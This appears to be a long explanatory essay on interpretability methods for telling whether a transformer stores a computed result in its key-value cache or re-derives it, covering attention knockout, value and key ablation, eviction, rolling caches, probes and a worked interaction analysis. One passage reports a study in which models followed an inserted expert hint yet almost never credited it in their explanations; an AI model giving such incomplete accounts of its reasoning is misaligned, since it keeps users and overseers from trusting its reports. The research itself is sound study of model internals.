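# Does a language model hold information or recompute it? What experiments that remove context can show

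## What does it mean for a language model to hold information or to recompute it?

A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from the text before it. Predicting well often requires something from much earlier, such as a number in a story, an instruction, or a choice the model seems to have made some paragraphs ago. The model may have worked out what it needs when it processed the earlier passage, and kept the result. Or it may work out the result only when it needs it, using the earlier passage, which is still available. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside neural networks, have begun to test which happens.

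Suppose a text begins "Tara had 17 coins and gave away 5. Tara lives near the harbour." It continues with several sentences about the weather and ends with the question "How many coins does Tara have left?" A competent model answers 12. That number appears nowhere in the text, so the model must have computed it at some point. The answer alone doesn't show when the model did this or, if it did so before reaching the question, where it held the number until then.

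### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a position in the sequence. The context is all the text the model can attend to when it produces its next token, including tokens it has already generated.

The model maintains a vector, a long list of numbers, at every position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the residual stream. At first it encodes little more than the token at that position. Each of the model's layers (34 in Gemma 3-4B, a small model from Google) then reads the vector in turn and adds something to it. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine which token is likely to come next.

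*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared memory, in a narrow sense of "memory". The layers at one position share a vector, but the next position starts with a new one, the embedding of its own token.

### Attention

Each layer has two parts. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position on its own, while attention brings in material from other positions. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, write a layer as

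$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i' = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$ on entry to the layer and $x_i'$ the same vector on exit. Only the attention term takes in more than one position. Whatever the vectors at the question contain about Tara's coins therefore arrived through attention, either straight from the first sentence or by way of some position in between.

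Attention consists of several heads that work side by side. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices, which stay fixed after training, and so obtains a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, give the full formula for what the head does next. Without the normalisation of the vectors and the rotation that encodes their positions, it comes to

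$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The key works like the label on a file, the value like the file's contents and the query like a search term. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the values. Suppose that there are only three positions to choose from and that the comparisons (the terms inside the exponential) come out at 4, 1 and 1. The weights are then about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so the head returns mostly the first value. One more matrix converts the output, and the layer adds it to the residual stream at position $i$.

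The condition $j \le i$ makes attention causal, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Adding new text therefore doesn't change the earlier vectors. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) calls this property causal prefix invariance. When the model processes "gave away 5", it has no access to the question that comes later, and the question can't change what the model computed there.

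Depth also limits what later positions can use. An attention head in layer 20 can read other positions only as they were on entry to layer 20. If an early position finishes the subtraction in layer 25, later positions cannot read the 12 until layer 26, and they have only the remaining layers to use it.

### The key-value cache

Since the earlier vectors never change, neither do the keys and values that the heads compute from them. Software that runs a transformer can therefore save these keys and values instead of recomputing them for each new token. The saved copies, one set per position and layer, are called the key-value cache, or KV cache. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes two stages. During prefill, the model processes the prompt and fills the cache. During decoding, it generates one token at a time and adds each token's keys and values to the cache.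 The cache is separate from the model's learned weights, which don't change during a conversation. Qasim and colleagues calculate that it takes up 136 kilobytes per token in Gemma 3-4B.

Deleting the cache and recomputing it from the same text gives the same keys and values. Qasim and colleagues tested whether this changes the output in six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They generated 30 tokens with the cache, then again without it, feeding in the entire sequence at every step. All 30 tokens matched in all six models, and generation without the cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

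Runs with and without a cache are mathematically equivalent, but on many real machines they are only approximately so. Computers round the results of their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the two kinds of run add in different orders. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared such runs in three models, on school mathematics problems with answers of up to 128 tokens. In 16-bit arithmetic, the two texts differed at some point in every case, but in 32-bit arithmetic the tokens no longer differed. The clean match over 30 tokens is probably due in part to the shorter output, because a rounding error changes the text only where two candidate tokens are nearly tied, and a longer answer gives more chances for near-ties. That test also used different models and a different number format.

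In *AnchorKV*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt caches bit for bit from saved residual vectors, provided that the precision, the low-level code and the division of the text into chunks all stayed the same. Changing only the chunks shifted the model's next-token scores by up to 1.25. A change of that size in a single score multiplies the token's odds by about 3.5. Anyone comparing a kept cache with a recomputed one therefore first has to find out how much of the difference comes from rounding.

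All this assumes a fixed text. If we delete Tara's first sentence and rerun the model on the rest, the keys and values at "harbour" change, because that position can no longer attend to the first sentence. A cache kept from the original run would still contain the old keys and values.

### Where a result can wait between tokens

After the model produces a token, the software normally discards the residual vectors from that step. It keeps only the token, which it adds to the text, and the new keys and values, which it adds to the cache. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most $\log_2 100{,}000$, or about 17 bits. A cache entry can hold far more, and the cache is the only place where an ordinary transformer can keep an earlier result that isn't in the text.

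Qasim and colleagues also tested whether the model carries any information outside the residual stream, from which the cache is computed. They replaced the residual vectors for a question about France with those for "What is the capital of Australia?", at each layer in turn. At every layer, the replacement made the model answer "Canberra", with exactly the same probabilities as in the Australian run. The architecture guarantees this result, so the test mainly checks that the experiment was implemented correctly.

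Some newer designs have another place to store information. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, one of the hybrid models that DeLise and Cromelin mention, replaces most of its attention layers with recurrent ones, which update a fixed-size state as they process the text. *LiveMem* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a recurrent memory to an existing transformer, so that some information can remain after the cache entries are gone.

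People who know how transformers work are half right when they say that the model has no memory between tokens. No computation happens between steps, the weights stay the same, and the text determines everything in the cache, which is why Qasim and colleagues can call the cache "a speed optimisation and nothing more". But the cache can still contain conclusions that the text never states. Suppose the model subtracts 5 from 17 while processing the first sentence and stores the 12 in the cache. If we wipe the cache and rerun the text, the model repeats the subtraction and puts the 12 back in the same place. Being able to rebuild the cache is therefore no evidence about whether later tokens use a finished result from it.

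The opposite claim, that the cache is the model's memory, is also only half right, because the cache can hold the inputs to a calculation without its result. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) calls the cache a "sufficient statistic" for the past, meaning that the next prediction needs nothing else from the earlier text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* planted representations of known concepts in models' activations and found that models have some ability to recall earlier internal representations and distinguish them from the text itself. But the cache has entries for "17" and "5" whether or not the model has subtracted one from the other, and a model that waited for the question before subtracting would depend on those entries just as much.

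### Three hypotheses about the number 12

The strongest claim is that the model has a continuously active representation of the result. On this view, it subtracts as soon as it has processed "gave away 5" and represents the 12 at every later position, including "harbour" and the sentences about the weather, where the number isn't needed. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations, should be able to find the 12 at any of these positions.

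Brains can keep a piece of information active in roughly this way. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the recurrent loops that sustain activity in the brain with the single forward pass of a transformer, where attention can access all past tokens equally. A transformer could imitate the loop only by copying the 12 from position to position. Each new position starts from its own token, so attention would have to fetch the 12 and write it into the residual stream again each time.

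In storage and recall, the model also subtracts early, but it stores the 12 in the keys and values at only one or a few positions. The position might be the full stop after "5", or the second "Tara", where the model may collect what the text has said about her. The weather sentences don't need to encode the number. When the model reaches the question, an attention head's query matches the key at the right position, and the head copies the 12 from there. Until then, the number stays in the cache and the model doesn't use it.

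In these experiments, the source of a piece of information is the tokens that introduced it, here "17" and "gave away 5". A carrier is a later position, such as the second "Tara", whose cached keys and values were computed while the source was visible, so they may contain information from it. A standing latent state is a result that the model computes once, keeps in its activations and uses later without going back to the evidence. Both the continuously active 12 and the stored 12 would count as standing latent states.

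If the model re-derives the answer, it does not compute 12 until it reaches the question, or the answer does not rely on any 12 computed earlier. The cache contains 17, 5 and the fact that Tara gave coins away. Attention heads at the question fetch these, and the layers above them do the subtraction at that point. The second "Tara" and the weather are not used in the calculation.

The word "recompute" can mislead because it has two meanings here. Software recomputes a cache by running the same text again, which restores everything the cache held, including any conclusions. A model that re-derives the 12 does so within a single run, by reading the evidence in its intact cache.

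Mixed cases are possible. The model might store copies of 17 and 5 at the second "Tara" without subtracting them, so that it holds the numbers but still has to compute the answer. It might also use stored results for easy sums and go back to the evidence for hard ones, or use both at once. As long as the model can still access the whole text, all of these methods give 12, so the answer alone cannot show which one it used.

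The same uncertainty applies to a model's mood, plan or commitment, which matter more than coins. If one of these is a standing state, it exists even between the moments when it shows. If the model re-derives it each time, only the text and a tendency to respond to it in the same way exist in between. The answer also determines whether deleting text deletes what the model learned from it. This already matters in practice, because Microsoft's Memento method trains models to summarise a finished block of reasoning and then clears the block's entries from the cache.

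## Why does a fully visible context hide the difference?

Let $C$ be the evidence in the context (here "17" and "gave away 5"), $S$ the result that the model may have stored, and $q$ the question. The result depends only on the evidence, so $S = f(C)$, where $f$ subtracts one number from the other. A model that stores the result answers with some function $h$ of the result and the question. A model that re-derives it answers with some function $g$ of the evidence and the question:

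$$\text{storage: } h(S, q) \qquad\qquad \text{re-derivation: } g(C, q)$$

Since $S = f(C)$, the storing model's answer is $h(f(C), q)$, which is also a function of the evidence and the question. $g$ could be that same function. If it is, the two models give the same answer to every question about every text, so asking more questions cannot tell them apart.

The result usually contains less information than the evidence. A model could not work out how many coins Tara started with from 12 alone, because 20 minus 8 is also 12. If it correctly answers 17, it must still have access to the evidence. But that doesn't tell us how it answers when asked how many coins she has left, because a model can store 12 and keep the evidence too.

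*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes two circuits, $M$ and $M^*$, that are small enough to check by hand. Both take two pairs of inputs, each either 0 or 1, and output 1 if the values match within both pairs or within neither. Circuit $M$ checks whether each pair matches and compares the two results. Circuit $M^*$ also checks whether the first pair matches, but it never uses the result and computes its output directly from the four inputs.

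The circuits agree on all 16 possible inputs. For 1, 1, 0, 1, both output 0, because only the first pair matches. If we change the value for "the first pair matches" from 1 to 0 in each circuit, the output of $M$ flips to 1 while the output of $M^*$ stays at 0, so only $M$ depended on that value, even though both circuits contained it.

### Consistent answers and rebuilt caches

When 17 and 5 stay in the context, a model that gives their difference as 12 ten times, in different wordings and after long digressions, may be reading a stored 12 or subtracting again each time. Even a consistent mistake is ambiguous, because a model that always answers 13 may have stored a wrong result once or may make the same mistake each time it subtracts.

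*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) calls this problem behavioural underdetermination. An observer who only sees an agent turn left at a junction can't tell whether it compared both routes, repeated a cached response or followed a simple local rule.

Asking a model to explain its answer does little to show whether it held information or recomputed it. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions stating that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Yet three of the four models tested attributed their answer to the expert in fewer than 2% of their explanations. The transcripts are consistent with the models reusing the original computation without mentioning the expert, but also with them constructing a reason from the question and answer in the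 context.

Rebuilding the cache from the same text also leaves the question open, because it restores any stored result along with the evidence. Deleting the evidence and then recomputing the whole cache removes both, so it can't settle the question either. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) proves that a run rebuilt this way depends only on the inputs that remain. Without 17 and 5, neither a model that stores the result nor one that re-derives it can compute 12, so both have to guess.

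### What a probe can and cannot find

Probing the model's activations doesn't avoid these problems, because a probe can find the same value whether the model stored it earlier or computed it at the question. Suppose a probe reads 12 from the residual stream at the end of the question. Attention may have fetched a stored 12 from the second "Tara", or it may have fetched 17 and 5, which the layers at the question then subtracted.

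Applying the probe at the second "Tara", before the question arrives, is more informative, but the probe may do the subtraction itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews ways to check for a related problem, in which a probe memorises its training examples. One is to train a second probe on random labels, which it can only memorise, and see how much better the real probe does. Many researchers also prefer linear probes, which can do little computation of their own, but subtraction is linear. If the vector encodes 17 along one direction and 5 along another, a linear probe can output 12 even if the model has never subtracted 5 from 17.

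Finding a result also doesn't show that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can contain "leftover" information that later computation never accesses, like the unused value in circuit $M^*$. A failed probe doesn't show that the result is missing, either. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues, the information may be there in a form that the probe cannot decode.

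Eftekharizadeh's experiment shows how little a model may use information that is present in its activations. In three models, a linear method recovered which option the expert had named, with an $R^2$ of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 would be perfect. This is expected because the option's letter is in the prompt. Eftekharizadeh then erased the recovered direction from the residual stream at the end of the question. At the start of the explanation, even in the most affected model, this shifted the next-token probabilities only 0.28% as far as changing the expert's choice in the prompt did. Erasing a direction fitted to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76% of that small shift.

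These failures don't prove that the explanations didn't depend on the expert, since the models could have used the information in another form or at another position. A fourth model passed the test on one measure, but the real edit in that case was roughly three to twelve times as large as the control edits, which may explain the result.

One useful check is to measure how well a classifier can predict the same thing from the text alone. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own hidden states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well as the models. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes for a model's decision whether to intervene beat a text classifier by a modest margin before the model reasoned and by a wide margin afterwards. This suggests that the decision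 formed during the reasoning. But by then the context also included the written reasoning, so a classifier trained on the prompt alone is no longer a complete comparison.

Sion used a stricter check while looking for traces of a route the model had not chosen. In pairs of artificial worlds, the model's choice and the cached keys for the remaining candidates stayed the same, but a different unchosen route continued in each. A decoder that receives only the unchanged information must give the same answer in both worlds, so it can be right in at most one of them and its accuracy cannot exceed 50%. Sion found an accuracy of 52.1% in the main test, statistically indistinguishable from chance. Even a clear success would not have established storage, because the prompts had to differ somewhere and the model could have used that difference.

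### Why editing the prompt is not enough

For the coin story, the two hypotheses make the same predictions:

| What we do | If the model stored the result | If the model re-derives it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask how many coins Tara has left | 12 | 12 |
| Reword the question or add more about the weather | 12 | 12 |
| Wipe the cache, rerun the whole text and ask | 12 | 12 |
| Delete the first sentence, rerun the rest and ask | A guess | A guess |
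| Probe the end of the question | The probe finds 12 | The probe finds 12 |
| Change 5 to 6, rerun and ask | 11 | 11 |
| Change 17 and 5 to 20 and 8, rerun and ask | 12 | 12 |

Changing 5 to 6 changes $C$ and $S$ together. The storing model processes the new text and stores 11, and the re-deriving model gets 11 from the new numbers. Changing the numbers to 20 and 8 alters the evidence but not the result, so both hypotheses still predict 12. To tell the hypotheses apart, we need to change the result while keeping the evidence the same. No edit to the text can do this, because $f$ gives only one result for each $C$.

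In every ordinary text, the stored result $S$ equals $f(C)$, the result the model would get by recomputing it from the evidence $C$. The two hypotheses, that the model holds the result and that it recomputes it, therefore predict the same output. To separate them, an experiment has to make $S$ differ from $f(C)$.

### Setting the source and the state independently

One way to tell the difference is to remove $C$ after the model has computed $S$. A model that uses a stored 12 should still be able to answer, while a model that needs 17 and 5 should not. *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) explains the logic for a model with a separate memory, where the past can affect a prediction through the visible text or the carried state. Once an observation has left the text window, it can affect predictions only through the state. In an ordinary transformer, the cache entries computed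 after the evidence have to serve as that state, so an experimenter must keep them while cutting off access to the evidence itself. DeLise and Cromelin do this by dropping the oldest cache entries without recomputing the rest.

The alternative is to change $S$ while $C$ stays in view. Suppose we replace the cached keys and values at the second "Tara" with those from a story in which the answer is 9. If the model uses the stored result, it should now answer 9, and if it goes back to the first sentence, it should still answer 12. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, ran this kind of test on decisions such as whether to cancel an order. Li left the correct order status visible but replaced later cache entries with ones from a context that called for the opposite decision. The models' decisions matched the replacement entries.

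Such a test also helps determine whether the state represents a fact. Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for this: the state carries information about the fact, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can be wrong. A probe tests only the first condition. The transplanted 9 is wrong about Tara's coins, so if the model answers 9, it has used the wrong value.

We also have to specify where the supposed result is and how the model encodes it. Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem by Sutter and others that, under mild assumptions, any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task if there is no limit on how we match the network's activity to the algorithm's steps. "The model stores 12" would then be true of any model that gets the answer right. The claim becomes testable if we say, for instance, that the cache entries at the second "Tara"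 contain the 12 and that replacing them will change the answer.

Research on introspection has run into the same difficulty. In one experiment, researchers altered a model's activations on some trials and asked whether it detected the change. The model's internal state was unusual on exactly those trials, so a correct report could mean that it had detected the alteration or only that it had detected something unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they used an unusual prompt to make the internal state unusual, instead of altering the activations. Four open-weight models often reported an alteration on those trials too.

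### Can time, errors or depth give the answer away?

Response time is a poor clue to whether a language model retrieved a 12 or computed one. People often take longer to work something out than to remember it, but a standard transformer puts every token through the same layers in both cases. The time per token depends mainly on the length of the cache and on the hardware. In Qasim and colleagues' tests, generation was slower without a cache, but rebuilding the keys and values of 500 tokens from saved residual vectors took only about 0.2 to 0.3 times as long as reading the stored copies from memory. These differences are unrelated to when the model subtracts.

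Even in people, timing can distinguish two theories only where they predict different times. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (Barenholtz, 2026) compared two theories of reading that both predict slower reading at improbable words. Telling them apart required a second measure, which only one theory predicted would matter.

Errors are somewhat more useful, but more mistakes on longer stories would fit both hypotheses. If Tara makes 20 transactions instead of one, a model that re-derives the total must gather all of them when it reaches the question, so we might expect more mistakes. A model that keeps a running total can also make a mistake at each update. With a 1% chance of error each time, it would have an 18% chance of at least one error after 20 updates.

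A mistake that carries over to other questions would be a better sign. If a model answers 13, then says that Tara would have 16 after finding 3 more, it may be using a stored 13. This is only suggestive, because the model could repeat the same faulty subtraction for both questions.

*Counting on Thinking* (2026) examined how models combine evidence from a sequence of letters. When the models reasoned in writing, they used evidence from across the sequence almost evenly, even though the final answer's attention to the original letters was still concentrated at the two ends. While reasoning, the models had gone back over the letters and written down counts, which the final answer could use. The models seem to have re-derived the information, stored it in the text, and then looked it up. To test this, the paper proposes altering the written counts or disrupting attention to them.

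Starting a calculation before the question doesn't let a model do more steps in sequence than it has layers. A later position can read an earlier one only at the depth that the earlier one has already reached, so a calculation spread over 40 positions still has only one stack of layers. Unless the model writes down intermediate results, this limit is the same whether it stores information or recomputes it, so the number of layers can't show which it does.

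Storage can still save some layers because the model can process the question and do the calculation in the same layers, at different positions. Suppose a 34-layer model needs 15 layers to process the question and 25 to do the calculation. If it can't start the calculation until it has processed the question, it needs 40 layers and fails. If it has already done the calculation at an earlier position, it can retrieve the result at the question's position in layer 26. A correct answer would then favour storage, but only if we knew how many layers each part required. The calculation might need fewer than we assume if the model uses a shortcut, such as adding 40 numbers in pairs, which takes six rounds.

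In models where each layer can attend only to a window of recent positions, depth sets a firm limit on how far information can travel. DeLise and Cromelin calculate this limit as $L(W-1)$ positions for $L$ layers and a window of $W$ positions, or 16,352 for 32 layers and a window of 512. Evidence farther back cannot affect the answer unless later text repeats it, and evidence within range may still have no effect.

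The layer at which a result appears gives more direct evidence. Li found that in three models the conclusion could be read at later tokens 31 to 39% of the way up the layers, while the position that produced the decision settled on an answer only at 73 to 77%. The conclusion was therefore available early enough for the model to fetch it, but this doesn't show that it did, because the roughly twelve layers in between could have been enough to work out the answer again.

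## How can context be removed partway through a text?

Attention heads at the question can get the information about Tara's coins by a direct route, attending to "17" and "gave away 5", or by a carrier route, attending to a later position that holds the information, such as the second "Tara". A test of whether the model stores this information has to block the direct route and leave the carrier route open.

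Experimenters remove context partway through a text by changing the attention scores or the cache, because editing the text can't do it. All of these interventions are forms of context ablation, but they block different paths by which the context can affect later computation, and some also disturb the rest of the computation.

### Blocking attention

Attention knockout stops chosen positions from attending to chosen earlier ones. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, proposed it, with genetics as their inspiration, to trace how a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". To stop position $r$ from attending to position $c$ in a layer, they set the score $s_{rc}$ to minus infinity in every head. They did this just before the softmax, the step that turns scores into weights:

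$$s_{rc} = -\infty \quad\Rightarrow\quad a_{rc} = \frac{e^{-\infty}}{\sum_m e^{s_{rm}}} = 0$$

Suppose an attention head at the question gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to "17", "Tara" and "harbour". If we block "17", the other two exponentials stay the same, but the weights must still add up to 1, so the other two weights become 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. In general, blocking a token with weight $w$ multiplies every other weight by $1/(1-w)$. The answer may change because the model has lost the 17, or because the weights on "Tara" and "harbour" have doubled.

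Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the subject ("Beats Music") in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2, which has 48 layers, and five at a time in GPT-J, which has 28. Blocking it in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. The design suits their aim of finding the layers where information reaches the last position.

A test of storage needs a wider block, because this one leaves other routes from the source to the last position. Heads in the other layers can still read the source, and heads at earlier positions in the question, such as "coins", could collect 17 and 5 and pass them on to the last position. The block therefore has to cover every layer and head, for every position in the question and the answer.

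### When the block has to begin

The block must begin after the model has computed the carriers and before it processes the first token of the question. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) follow this order in *Positions Are Not Facts*, which studies updating facts in a cache. They first have the model process the whole history with nothing hidden. They then copy the cache for each condition and hide the old record while the model processes the question and generates its answer. Neither the stored keys and values nor their positions change.

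If we block attention to Tara's first sentence from the beginning, we close both routes. The second "Tara" can't take anything from that sentence, so a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model stores information. If we start blocking too late, the direct route stays partly open, because the first few tokens of the question can still collect the evidence. A right answer would then look like storage even though the model had read the numbers before the block began.

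We also have to decide where the source ends. The token "5" can attend to "17", so the model may already have computed the 12 at that position. If we hide "5" along with the rest of the evidence, we also hide a place where the 12 may be stored. A failure would then be evidence only against storage at later positions.

### Changing what the cache holds

An experimenter can also change the source's cache entries instead of blocking attention to it. In value ablation, the keys stay the same and the values change. If we set the value at "17" to zero, the head still gives that token a weight of 0.5 but gets nothing from it. "Tara" and "harbour" keep their weights of 0.3 and 0.2, so the head outputs the same mixture as it would under a block, but at half the strength. This avoids the amplification that blocking causes, but later layers receive an unusually weak signal from the head.

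Zeroing a token's key can increase the attention it gets. A key of zero gives a score of 0 with any query, and since $e^0 = 1$, the token stays in the softmax. Suppose the exponentials of the three scores are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which gives the weights we started with. Zeroing the first key raises its exponential to 1 and changes the weights to 0.67, 0.2 and 0.13, so the head takes more from "17" than before. Zhou and colleagues tried zeroing keys, values or both in nine models, aiming to weaken an outdated fact without harming other answers. No single operation did this in all nine.

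Replacing the value with an average is less drastic. We could run many versions of the story with different numbers, average the values at the position of "17", and put the average into the cache. The average may still encode that Tara had some number of coins, but not how many. However, it may not resemble any value the model normally produces.

Swapping replaces entries with real ones from another run. For example, we could replace the entries at "17" with those from a story in which Tara starts with 20 coins. A model that goes back to the evidence should then answer 15, while a model that uses a result stored at the second "Tara" should still answer 12. This is a conflict test, like the earlier swap at the second "Tara", but it changes the evidence instead of the stored result.

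Li used four caches to study decisions that depend on one changeable field, such as an order's status:

- the stale cache, with the old status and the old later entries;
- a field-only cache, with entries for the new status but the old later entries;
- a full-downstream cache, in which Li recomputed everything after the field;
- an oracle cache, from a clean run on the new text.

Replacing the stale cache with the oracle cache changes the decision. Li scored each cache by how much of that change it reproduced, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The field-only cache is the informative one, because its visible evidence and its carriers support different decisions. The full-downstream cache should match the oracle, so it also shows whether the editing procedure works.

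*KVEraser* (2026) replaces the cache entries for an unwanted span with learned ones and reuses the rest of the cache. The paper acknowledges that the entries after the span still reflect the erased text. A model could therefore behave as if it had never read the span while those later entries still contained information from it.

### Eviction, rolling caches and restart

Eviction deletes entries from the cache. If the remaining entries keep their positions, evicting the source from every layer affects later tokens in the same way as blocking their attention to it in every layer, because the softmax leaves out the same terms. The carriers keep any information they received from the source. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) found an example while building a system for reusing caches. It put a person's name before a passage, kept only the passage's cache entries, and then asked the model to say the name.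 The model said the correct name for 35 of 100 names.

In hybrid models, eviction and blocking don't remove all of the context. Qwen3.8-27B has both recurrent and attention layers, and Zhou and colleagues could hide the old record only from the attention layers. The model had already computed its recurrent states from context that included the record, and those states did not change. Such a model can therefore pass the test without using the cached carriers.

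A rolling cache drops one position at a time. DeLise and Cromelin filled a cache with the first 512 tokens of a text. The model then processed each further token using the cache, added that token's entries and dropped the oldest position. Each further token can therefore attend only to the 512 positions before it. A sentence 100 tokens after Tara's numbers can attend to them. A sentence 600 tokens after them can attend only to positions in between, which may hold information from the numbers. Information can therefore reach tokens that could never attend to its source directly.

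The model drops the oldest position only after it has processed the new token, so when it answers, it can still attend to one position beyond the last 512 tokens. When a secret code was at that position, all five models answered correctly in every trial, but this is not evidence of storage because they could still attend to the code directly. When the code was one position further back, they could no longer do so, and accuracy ranged from 32% to 100%.

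DeLise and Cromelin compared the rolling cache with a run on the full text and a run that recomputed the last 512 tokens from scratch. The recomputed run is a restart, so it closes the direct route and also ensures that the carriers contain no information from the removed source.

Restart is most useful as a comparison with a kept cache. Microsoft's Memento method hides a block of reasoning only after the model has finished summarising it. Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, ran the same model in two ways. In normal use, the model kept the summary's cache entries, which it had computed while the block was still visible. In the restart condition, it generated the summary in the same way but then recomputed the entries from the prompt and the summaries alone. Accuracy on a mathematics competition was 66.1% in normal use and 50.8% with restart. Recomputing the entries doesn't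 change a summary's wording, which suggests that the difference in the entries caused the drop.

This comparison favours the kept cache in one respect, because during training the model only used summary entries it had computed with the block in context. Part of the drop may occur because restarted entries were not part of that training.

For Tara's story, the main interventions compare as follows, if each begins after the story and before the question:

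| Intervention | Direct route | Carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Block attention to the source in all layers | Closed | Unchanged |
| Set the source's values to zero | Closed for its content, but its keys still take up weight | Unchanged |
| Replace the source's values with averages | Open only for what the averaged stories have in common | Unchanged |
| Swap the source's entries | Open, with different evidence | Unchanged |
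| Swap the carriers' entries | Open | From another story |
| Evict the source | Closed | Unchanged |
| Use a rolling cache | Closed once the source drops out | Unchanged until they drop out too |
| Restart without the source | Closed | Recomputed without the source |

### Crossing the two routes

Closing one route shows what the model can do with the other. To find out how the routes work together, we need all four combinations of two conditions: whether the question can attend to the source, and whether the carriers could attend to it when the model computed them. Suppose we test a model on many stories like Tara's, with four possible answers to each, and get these invented results:

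| | Carriers could attend to the source | Carriers could not attend to the source |
|---|---|---|
| Question can attend to the source | 98% correct | 95% correct |
| Question cannot attend to the source | 60% correct | 25% correct |

The model scores 98% in an ordinary run, which shows that it can do the task. It scores 95% when we block attention from the later text to the source while it reads the story, then lift the block at the question. The carriers contain nothing from the source in this second run, so it tests whether the model can work out the answer when asked.

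To get the 60% score, we let the model read the story normally and start the block at the question, which tests what the model can do with the carriers alone. To get the 25% score, we keep the block in place throughout. Guessing among four options would also give 25%, so a higher score would mean that the block lets information through or that something else in the text gives the answer away.

The text and the positions are the same in all four runs, so only the two conditions differ. Informative carriers add 3 points when the question can attend to the source (98 − 95) and 35 points when it cannot (60 − 25). The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

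$$(98 - 95) - (60 - 25) = 98 - 95 - 60 + 25 = -32$$

A negative interaction means that the two routes are partly redundant. Either can often supply the answer alone, so the carriers matter much less when the model can also read the source. The model can answer many questions from the carriers, but someone who compared only 98 with 95 might conclude that they hardly matter.

The size of the interaction is harder to interpret, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The direct route adds 70 points to the 25% baseline, and the carrier route adds 35. If the gains added up, the model would score 130% with both routes. Its actual score can be at most 100%, so the interaction must be −30 points or lower.

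Suppose that each route works in a certain share of the stories, that the two routes fail independently, and that the model guesses when neither works. A score of 95% then means that the direct route works in 93.3% of stories, and 60% means that the carrier route works in 46.7%. At least one route would work in 96.4% of stories, and lucky guesses would raise the accuracy to 97.3%. This is close to the 98% in the table, so these figures give little reason to think that either route helps or hinders the other.

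A model that only re-derives answers might score 98% whenever the question can attend to the source and 25% otherwise. A model that only uses stored results might get the same two scores, depending instead on whether the carriers are informative. The interaction is zero in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the four individual scores. If each route alone gave 35%, having both gave 98%, and having neither gave 25%, the interaction would be +53. The model would then need both routes, perhaps because the carriers helped it find the right part of the source.

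Scores without an upper limit avoid the ceiling, but they can mislead in other ways. Zhou and colleagues measured how strongly models preferred an updated value to the outdated one, as the difference between their log probabilities. Hiding the old record increased this preference in all eight models, relative to hiding an equal number of irrelevant tokens. But in seven of them, the probability of the updated value typically fell, and the preference grew because the probability of the outdated value fell proportionally more.

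Published experiments cover different parts of this grid. Zhou and colleagues compared full access to the source, access blocked from the question onward, and a run in which the model recomputed the later entries without access to the source. Kontonis and colleagues compared the two cells in which later text cannot attend to the source.

Li gives an example of the remaining cell, where the question can attend to the source but the carriers could not. In 80 cases, one line named the setting that decided the outcome, and the setting's value appeared elsewhere. Llama-3.1-8B made the same decision as in a full run 46% of the time when Li computed the cache entries for the two parts separately and then joined them, and 76% of the time when the two parts were in one block. The same split lowered the rate by only 4 points when the facts were independent. So for linked facts, the carriers contributed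 something even though the model could still read both parts.

### What else changes when context disappears

The amplification in the softmax is worst when the removed tokens are at the start of a text. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and kept only the latest 1,024 cache entries. The model's perplexity, which is lower when it predicts the text better, rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 brought it down to 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the content of those tokens made little difference.

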